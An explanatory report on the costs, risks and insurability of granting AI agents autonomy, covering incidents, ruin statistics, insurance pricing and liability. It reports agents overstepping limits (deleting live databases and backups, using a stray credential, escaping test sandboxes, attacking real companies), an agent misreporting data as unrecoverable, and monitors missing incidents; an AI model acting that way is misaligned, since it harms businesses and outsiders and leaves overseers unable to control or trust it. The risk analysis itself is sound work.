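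In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback function. Replit then began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

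Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, came closer to a permanent loss in February 2026. Claude Code was working from an outdated record of his cloud systems and deleted the live course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about a day later. He now pays Amazon 10% more for better support.

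In April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was working on a test system and used a credential it had found in an unrelated file. The hosting company, Railway, stored the backups with the data, so the deletion removed them too. The newest separate copy was three months old, but Railway later recovered the more recent data.

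Each case had an ordinary cause, and the final loss was small only because a recoverable copy survived. Grigorev and Crane didn't know they had one. Because recovery was partly luck, these cases are better evidence of how often agents delete things than of how often a company can recover.

### Break-ins during tests

Several developers found in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic has identified four such incidents. The same outside partner built all the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security vendor's database. An internal research model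 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outsiders' systems.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This matters for estimating risk because a reckless model may cause trouble wherever it is used, while a company can correct a configuration error once.

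The largest incident involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their isolated test environment in July, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

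TechTarget reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company's systems in a similar test. Google has confirmed that Gemini entered three companies' systems.

These incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent in an ordinary business would do the same. In the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers had asked the models to carry out attacks and had reduced the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that Claude Code's automated check would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied closely. The tests are better evidence of how much damage an agent can do when a barrier fails.

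### Ruin without AI

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost its independence because of a faulty software update. On August 1, 2012, it began using new trading software that staff had installed on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent out unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

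Investors rescued Knight with $400 million within days, leaving existing shareholders with less than a third of the company. Knight merged with a rival, Getco, the following year.

Nobody could have approved those trades one at a time, since they averaged about 1,500 a second. An automatic limit on Knight's total exposure could have stopped them. The commission fined the firm $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

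### A restriction that Anthropic paid for

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

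To reduce risk, Anthropic suspended every internal test that needs the live web, including the harmless ones. Nobody has published the dollar value of what it gave up. By the going-concern rule, the suspension makes sense if the tests were worth less per year than the company's value multiplied by the fall in its annual chance of ruin. The minimal harm so far doesn't settle whether the suspension was worthwhile, because it also prevents worse incidents that haven't happened yet.

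Anthropic gave up fairly little by suspending tests with live web access, because it can run many tests on a simulated web and customers can still use Claude online. Tests without live access are safer, but they may reveal less about how a model behaves when its actions have real consequences. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

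### How little a clean record proves

If a company's annual chance of ruin is *p*, its chance of avoiding ruin for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Annual chance of ruin to rule out | Clean company-years needed | Significance for the example company |
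|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | Assumed risk under full autonomy |
| 0.64% | About 470 | Risk above which the gate is worth its cost |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | Assumed risk with the gate |
| 0.05% | About 6,000 | Assumed risk with full review |

If the record contains one ruinous failure in *n* company-years, the upper bound on the risk rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 4,700 company-years.

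Knight was founded in 1995 and operated for 17 years before its disaster. From that record, one could have ruled out only an annual chance of ruin above about 16%.

Counting actions instead of years doesn't shorten the record needed to rule out a 1% annual chance of ruin. The example company's agent takes 365,000 actions a year, so it would need about 109 million harmless actions, or 300 years of work.

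The upper bound is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, not the most likely value. A company with protected backups and strict spending limits may have good reason to believe that its risk is much lower, but its clean record adds little support for that belief. The chance of going ten years without ruin is 99% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 90% if it is 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would end up only 52% confident in the lower one.

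### Why pooling records is difficult

Observing 3,000 companies for one year could in principle provide 3,000 company-years of data. The sample would have to include companies that failed, because a survey of businesses still using agents would find no ruined ones, however high the risk.

The companies would also need to fail independently, and many of them use the same few models. Suppose one model has a flaw that, when something triggers it, ruins every company using it. A clean year at 3,000 such companies is then only one trial of that flaw, and the upper bound on its annual chance is 95%. The Hugging Face incident shows how widely a failure can spread among agents. Redwood Research, which investigated it with METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. Counting 700 independent failures would be a mistake, because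 the agents shared discoveries and influenced one another. In Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company without any such contact. (Errors also cluster within a single agent's session.)

Models change too quickly to accumulate a long record. If 1,000 companies use a model for six months before it is replaced, a clean record gives 500 company-years and an upper bound of 0.6% a year. That would be just enough to justify full autonomy for the example company, but by then the evidence would be about an old model. The replacement could be safer or more dangerous. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

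Even a model's developer can miss failures or find them late. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set, which contained a fourth incident. That incident dated from January, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Those searches also show how much a failure rate depends on the denominator. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search. All four involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the last. The first rate is nearly 3,000 times the second. A company instead needs the rate among runs where the model had both a reason to attack and a way out.

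Most companies keep far less complete records than Anthropic and have little reason to publish their failures. A company can rarely hide a bankruptcy, but it may be able to hide the cause. If only half of ruinous agent failures became publicly known as such, it would take about 6,000 company-years without a publicly known case to show that the risk was below 0.1%.

Future failures may also be harder to detect. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, because current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. But Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several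 properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. If monitoring gets worse, a company could detect fewer incidents while its risk stayed the same or rose.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are far more common than ruin, so they can provide evidence much sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had exploited various faults in the company's test environments without compromising any system outside them. In each case, one barrier failed, and another barrier or luck kept the failure from becoming serious.

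A company can estimate the chance of a disaster by multiplying the number of dangerous attempts by the chance that each barrier fails. Suppose an agent tries to delete live data ten times a year, the automated check misses 11% of the attempts, and one restoration in a hundred fails. The chance of a permanent loss is then 10 × 0.11 × 0.01, or about 1.1% a year. The company could estimate the number of attempts from a few months of logs and the failure rates from tests and practice restorations, without waiting for a disaster.

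The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If the agent can delete the backups along with the data, as it could at PocketOS, the last barrier disappears and the expected rate rises a hundredfold, to about one permanent loss a year.

A near miss can also look safer than it was. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

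A near miss also doesn't help if nobody understands it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the faults they had found and allowed testing to resume. The agents regained internet access by July 8, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until July 19.

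### What a single probability leaves out

Anthropic has far more information about its models than any customer, and it still struggles to show that their risk is low. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The report's main claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and its listed limitations include that capabilities or behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

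In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

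A low risk estimate based on a model's unwillingness to do something dangerous may also hold for a more capable successor with the same disposition. But if the model is safe because it can't do it, the estimate may fail with the next release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

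METR was assessing the risk of catastrophe, not of one customer's bankruptcy, but a customer's estimate has the same weakness. If an agent has never deleted a company's backups, the company should ask whether the agent lacks the access, lacks the skill or has never had a reason to try, only the first of which the company controls.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled way exists to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be, even over the next few months. Cotra wants developers and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

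A company that puts one probability into a formula hides this uncertainty and may also get the wrong answer. Suppose the example company thinks there is a 90% chance that full autonomy carries a 0.1% annual risk of ruin, and a 10% chance that it carries a 10% annual risk. The average annual risk is 1.09%. Suppose also that the gate removes nine-tenths of the risk in either case.

| Method | Value under full autonomy | Value with the gate |
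|---|---|---|
| Put the average risk into the going-concern formula | $264 million | $277 million |
| Value the company at each risk, then average the values | $280 million | $278 million |

The gate is better under the first method, and full autonomy is better under the second. The second method is correct if the risk is constant but unknown. A company with a 10% annual risk would have about a 65% chance of failing within ten years. The first method instead spreads that risk over every future year, including the safe company's years.

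The second result is also fragile. If the company put the chance of the high risk at 12% instead of 10%, the gate would again be slightly better. No company could justify choosing one figure over the other from the incidents so far.

A shared record could still help show whether the risk is as high as 10% a year. About 30 company-years without a ruinous failure would make that implausible, as long as the companies used the same version of the model and had no latent flaw in common. Showing that the risk is 0.1% rather than 1% would take far longer, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

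## What do insurers charge for agent autonomy, and what will they not cover?

A company that can't estimate its own chance of ruin could ask an insurer what it would charge to cover the risk. The premium would be the nearest thing to a market price of ruin, because insurers lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. If an insurer quoted for the same agent with and without an automated gate, the difference between the two premiums would be the price of the extra autonomy.

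A premium has to cover the average claim, the cost of holding capital against very large claims, and administration. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write it as

*P* = (1 + θ) E[*L*] + λ ES₉₅(*L*)

Here *L* is the loss the insurer would have to pay, θ is a margin on the average loss, and ES₉₅ is expected shortfall at the 95% level. The factor λ sets how much of that expected shortfall the customer pays for. In the worked example, θ is 5%, λ is 0.3 and administration adds $50.

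Suppose the example company buys cover that pays $20 million after a ruinous failure. The table ignores administration.

| Limits on the agent | Premium if λ is 0.3 | Added earnings after premium | Premium if λ is 1 | Added earnings after premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | $1.41 million | $2.59 million | $4.21 million | −$0.21 million |
| Automated gate | $0.14 million | $2.36 million | $0.42 million | $2.08 million |
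| Review of every action | $0.07 million | $0.93 million | $0.21 million | $0.79 million |

The gate becomes the better choice once λ is above about 0.36. At a λ of 1, the premium for full autonomy is more than it earns. Xu and colleagues simulated an insurer with no outside capital or reinsurance. Its premiums covered claims and administration in 23.8% of simulations when λ was 0.3, and in 79.8% when it was 1. An insurer with plenty of capital and many unrelated customers could safely charge much less.

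With λ at 0.3, the premium for a rare all-or-nothing loss is about seven times the expected claim, so a premium is a poor guide to the probability of ruin unless one knows the loadings.

Insurance can also be worth far more to the company than the $20 million it pays out, because a timely payout lets the company survive and keep its future earnings. If the cover paid for every ruinous failure, at the lower premiums, the company would be worth about $282 million under full autonomy and $279 million with the gate, compared with $267 million and $278 million without insurance. Insurance would therefore make full autonomy slightly better than the gate. Exclusions can matter as much as premiums, though, because the gate would be better again if the cover excluded more than about 9% of ruinous failures and premiums stayed the same.

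### What insurers exclude

In the United States, insurers are preparing to exclude AI from many standard business policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies on January 1, 2026. In July, it confirmed that it was drafting others for AI agents.

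Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but does not require it to. AIG, for example, obtained approval but has no current plans to use it. Some exclusions are worded very broadly. W.R. Berkley's applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleges that AI was involved.

The general liability exclusions probably matter less for agents than their number suggests. General liability policies mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property, so they would seldom pay a company whose agent had deleted the company's records. Cyber insurance is more relevant because it covers system recovery and lost business. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions.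 QBE, for instance, says it will still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

Much current cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate that over 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent and largely unpriced. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents. Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

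If the estimate is roughly right, most insured companies pay nothing extra when they give an agent more autonomy. Their insurers bear part of the added risk without charging for it, at least until the policy comes up for renewal. This encourages companies to restrict their agents too little. Companies also can't be sure they are covered, because a court may have to decide how to interpret a policy that doesn't mention AI.

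### What companies can buy

A small market has grown up alongside the exclusions. CSIS describes several of the products.

| Seller | What the cover is for | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model's accuracy falling below an agreed level | The insurer and customer must agree on a measure for that use |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
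| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million, with certification and quarterly outside tests |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For mid-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies with their own generative models |

AXA XL's condition excludes companies that only use someone else's model, which is most companies. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) describes a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee but had to buy a special policy.

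Few prices have been published. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. These ranges don't show how much a customer would save by adding an approval step, so we can't yet tell from them what insurers charge for autonomy.

A company could still compare a single quote with its own estimate of the risk. An insurer that offered the example company $20 million of cover for $300,000 a year would lose money on average if the annual chance of a full claim were above 1.5%. With the loadings in Xu and colleagues' worked example, the quote would imply a chance of about 0.2%. However, a new insurer might be charging too little in order to win business.

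The example company could buy enough insurance to cover its $20 million of capital, but a larger company might not be able to. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by AIUC with insurers, brokers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It also says agents are becoming harder to insure, because their capabilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability.

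### Who attacked, and who is liable?

Most cyber policies are written for losses that begin with a security event, such as an intruder entering a system or an employee stealing data. An agent can cause the same losses using access its owner gave it. In a Reuters example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no conventional hacker, and there may be no unauthorized access at the outset. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may also treat that as a non-cyber event.

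*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the deletion at PocketOS as a test case. The deletion is hard to classify because the agent was an authorized tool but used a credential it had merely come across. An insurer could call it either unauthorized access or a tool's error. The outcome may depend on how the policy defines "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover an agent's actions at all.

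The law is no clearer when an agent harms an outsider. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, points out that the US Justice Department has long experience of prosecuting hackers, but it is uncertain whom to hold accountable when an AI hacks on its own. In October, the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over rogue agents, according to a summary on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026). People in the industry fear that lawsuits could hold the heads of AI companies, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, responsible for what their models do, and that the companies' directors' and officers' insurers might then have to pay.

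A customer usually has little recourse against the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

These uncertainties affect price as well as cover. An insurer that doesn't know which losses a court will make it pay can't calculate its average claim, even if it knows how often agents fail. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, adds that an agent leaves little record of what it did and may behave differently when given the same task again.

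### Pricing one task at a time

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer shouldn't charge everyone who uses the same model the same price. An agent that changes a database may do no harm in a test environment but could ruin a financial firm. They instead insure one customer's use of an agent for one task, with a log of every action the agent takes.

Fixed rules score each action for how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The score for irreversibility multiplies the rest. It is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. A risk score *R* for the whole task then combines the average action with the most dangerous ones, and the chance of a loss is

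*p* = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6*R*))

In the worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Six of its ten actions only read or search files. The estimated chance of a loss is 5.9% before the database update, rises to 22.6% when the agent makes the update without a trial run, and ends at 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the expected shortfall is about $18,327. The premium is therefore 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50, or $12,324.

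Paying 42% of the amount at stake to insure one database update makes no sense when a trial run would cost far less. The exact figures are doubtful too, because the formula gives a 4.7% chance of loss to an agent that has only read files. But the example shows which action makes the task expensive to insure, and so where a restriction would help most.

Xu and colleagues tested their pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. A flat premium that depended only on the product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average. Basing the premium on the customer, task and log reduced the average error to $569. The flat premium overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. In a real market, the low-risk customers would leave, the premium would rise for the remaining customers, and more of those customers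 would leave.

Accurate pricing was easy in the simulation because each log was generated from the task's true chance of failure, with some random noise added. The rank correlation between the estimated and true chances was 0.95. The scores were much less informative on 5,000 real logs from coding agents. Given one failed run and one successful run, someone using the scores would correctly identify the failed one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

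Nobody knows whether the dollar amounts are right, because no history of insurance claims for agent failures was available. Xu and colleagues based the amounts on rules and on 31 public losses, from $812 for Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a customer, to billions for a cyberattack on a payments company. Experts who reviewed 300 of the classifications accepted 295 without changes, which is evidence that the rules are reasonable, but they couldn't check the rules against claims. Xu and colleagues say their results can help compare ways of pricing and controlling agents but shouldn't be used as actual insurance rates.

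The method also applies only to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. Without those limits, an insurer would have no comparable past tasks to base a price on. A company may therefore have to restrict an agent before it can insure it, so some of the performance it gives up makes the agent insurable as well as safer.

### Moving a loss and preventing it

Insurance moves a financial loss from the company to the insurer, but it doesn't restore data an agent has deleted or undo the harm to customers who relied on it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, better pricing alone didn't change how large the worst losses were. Those losses fell only when the insurer also controlled what the agent did, by requiring a review or a sandbox whenever the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of the control.

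The test used 1,000 real logs of coding agents, with an invented customer and loss attached to each. With no control, the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks was about $11,000.

| Control | Tasks it interrupts | Average loss in the worst 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the recommendations of a panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
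| Intervene when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last method cut the tail loss by 72% while interrupting the fewest tasks. This supports choosing which actions to interrupt by their expected harm instead of blocking whole types of tool. The 72% figure is less certain because the researchers assumed how much loss each intervention would prevent. Anthropic's test with paid testers suggests that human reviewers may catch far less than that.

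Even a poor reviewer can be worth the cost when an action is dangerous enough. In the database example, the update adds almost $4,900 to the expected loss, and a review for that type of customer costs $80 in the study. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of such losses would reduce the expected loss by about $660.

The insurer's rule is based only on claims, which exclude the deductible and any loss above the policy limit. If a $30 million failure would produce a $20 million claim, the insurer will spend less on preventing it than the company would want. The company should apply the same rule to its whole loss, including the future earnings it would lose in a ruinous failure.

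### Why a shared model defeats pooling

Insurers normally reduce risk by selling to many customers whose losses are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 companies like the example company each have a 1% annual chance of a $20 million claim. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect ten claims a year, and $400 million would cover all the claims in more than 99.8% of years. That is $400,000 per customer, compared with the $20 million each would need to cover its own claim.

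Now suppose one faulty model update could harm every customer at once. Let *q* be the annual chance of such an update, μ₁ the average claim per customer if it happens, and μ₀ the average if it doesn't. Xu and colleagues prove that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The insurer can't remove this risk by selling more policies, because the formula doesn't contain the number of customers. If the whole 1% risk comes from a shared update, the standard deviation of the average claim is about $2 million however many customers there are. With 1,000 independent customers, it would be about $63,000. To survive a bad update affecting 1,000 customers, the insurer would need $20 billion, or $20 million per customer, so pooling wouldn't reduce the capital needed for each one. With less, its chance of failure would be at least 1% a year.

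The problem remains when only a little of the risk is shared. If a faulty update accounts for a tenth of each customer's risk, the standard deviation can't fall below about $630,000, ten times the figure for 1,000 independent customers.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could not afford a single mistake by an AI provider that led to "1,000 or 10,000 losses". In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organizations. Such an exclusion would keep the insurer solvent and make the remaining cover cheaper, but the premium would not include the risk of such events. A low premium under such a policy would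 therefore not be evidence that the model is safe.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Terrorism insurance has the same two problems: little useful history, and many losses that occur at once. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which has the federal government share catastrophic terrorism losses with insurers. The Treasury also requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In the 2024 scenario, a bomb contaminated part of Atlanta, and insurers were asked to estimate the likely property damage, lost business and medical claims.

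*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The government might describe a faulty update to a widely used model and ask each insurer to add up the claims it would face. This would show how much of the loss fell on the same few insurers, which can't be learned from any one company's incident record.

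The exercise would estimate the cost of a disaster but not its probability, and insurers need both to set a premium. It would also be harder to carry out than the terrorism version. An insurer knows the addresses of the buildings it covers and can count those near a blast, but it often doesn't know which AI models its customers use or what those models are allowed to do. A survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, quoted by CSIS, found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI. A first AI exercise might be most useful for forcing insurers to collect that data.

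Catastrophe bonds could supply investors' estimate of the missing probability. Investors in such a bond receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds for AI disasters, with each developer paying a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. If investors stood to lose everything in a disaster and accepted 3% a year above the safe rate, they would presumably put its annual chance below 3%. But investors have no more data than insurers do, and the price would also depend on how precisely the bond defined a disaster.

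### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to demand safer behaviour from its customers. US fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities have since made many of its model codes law. Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that insurers could regulate AI similarly. An insurer might offer a lower premium to a company that protects its backups, or refuse to cover one that lets an agent make payments without a cap.

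In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers enforced their requirements inconsistently and may have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS replies that those insurers had no reliable way to inspect their customers' security, and recommends that licensed independent organizations verify AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed that idea, funded the CSIS report.

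The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the proposed laws would license verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. The ban on owning shares would remove one conflict of interest, but verifiers would still depend on developers for their fees.

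Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is likely to develop, as it did for cyber risk. The new products are some evidence for this view. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and a company deciding on its agent's permissions this year can buy only the policies now on sale.

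Private insurers also answer to shareholders, who gain nothing when the insurer prevents a loss it wouldn't have had to pay. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has a strong reason to stop an agent from causing a $50 million loss, but no further financial reason to stop the damage from reaching $500 million.

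## Who bears a loss larger than the organization can pay?

An AI agent can cause a loss larger than its company's capital and insurance combined. Under limited liability, the shareholders lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Customers, suppliers and other outsiders bear the rest of the loss, although they had no say in how much autonomy the company gave its agent.

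Suppose the example company's agent has a 1% annual chance of doing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the company can lose only its $20 million of capital, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year. The automated gate would cut the chance to 0.1% and so prevent $18 million of expected harm a year. The company would save only $180,000 of that, and the gate costs it $1.5 million, so it is better off financially without the gate.

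### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people and companies that can't pay everything a court holds them liable for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. They may therefore take up an activity they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm, and they spend too little on care when they do. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

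Let *x* be annual spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *H* the harm it would do and *y* the most the company can lose. The best spending for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, but a risk-neutral company minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Suppose each $1 million a year spent on restrictions halves the 1% chance of a $2 billion accident. The best amount for society is then about $3.8 million a year. A company with $20 million to lose would spend nothing, because the first million would reduce its expected loss by only $100,000. It would spend something only if it had more than about $144 million to lose.

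The owners of a healthy company have more to lose than its capital. The example company's owners have about $287 million at stake, including the going-concern value under full autonomy, and would spend about $1 million a year. That is still far too little, since it leaves a 0.5% annual chance of the failure. A company could also shrink its stake by putting the agent in a subsidiary with few assets and little value of its own.

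Counting the harm to outsiders doesn't justify every restriction. Even at $2 billion of harm, the gate is still better than full review, which becomes the better choice only at $3 billion.

The legal rule also affects how much care a company takes. Under strict liability, a company must pay whenever it causes harm, while under a negligence rule it can avoid liability by taking due care. In the example, a company with about $740 million at stake would spend the full $3.8 million under a negligence rule but only $2.4 million under strict liability. A company with $20 million at stake would spend nothing under either rule. A negligence rule also requires courts to decide what due care means for an AI agent.

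Liability insurance could cover the losses a company can't pay, but a company with little to lose has little reason to buy it. If the example company bought $2 billion of cover, 99% of the premium would pay for losses beyond its $20 million of capital. A government could make the cover compulsory. Shavell shows that this leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe how much care a company takes and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any care. The policies now sold for AI agents cover far less than $2 billion.

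Other remedies are also incomplete. A minimum-capital rule keeps out companies with too little at stake, but Shavell (2005) points out that it can also exclude someone who could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Holding a parent company liable works if the parent has assets and can control the subsidiary. Safety rules can require care directly, but a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so too many companies may use agents.

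### How competition loosens restrictions

Suppose two companies like the example company compete for the same customers, and a company without the gate takes customers worth more than $1 million a year from a rival that has it. Each company is then better off dropping the gate, whatever the other does. If both drop it, neither gains customers, and each is worth $267 million, compared with $278 million if both keep it. A rule requiring both to keep the gate would make both sets of owners better off, even before counting any benefit to outsiders.

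Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that companies that would prefer to leave some decisions to humans may have to hand them to AI, because rivals without such limits will be faster and cheaper. They expect this pressure to contribute to AI taking over the most important decisions.

The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how much a restriction reduces output. If the two companies found a gate that reduced output less, a rival would gain less by dropping it and might take too few customers to make that worthwhile. Better automated checks could therefore reduce both the lost output and the competitive pressure to drop the gate.

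### Why a company may restrict too much

Companies may also be more cautious than society would want. Shavell notes that an owner who dislikes risk and can pay for all the harm would presumably take more than the efficient amount of care. A manager may be even more cautious, because managers receive little of what an AI agent earns but could be fired or sued if it fails.

Reputation can have the same effect. If customers leave after a minor failure, the company loses their business but its rivals gain it, so the company's loss is larger than society's. A company may also hold back for fear of provoking new rules. That fear is probably strongest in the largest companies, since a small one would bear only a small part of what new rules cost its industry.

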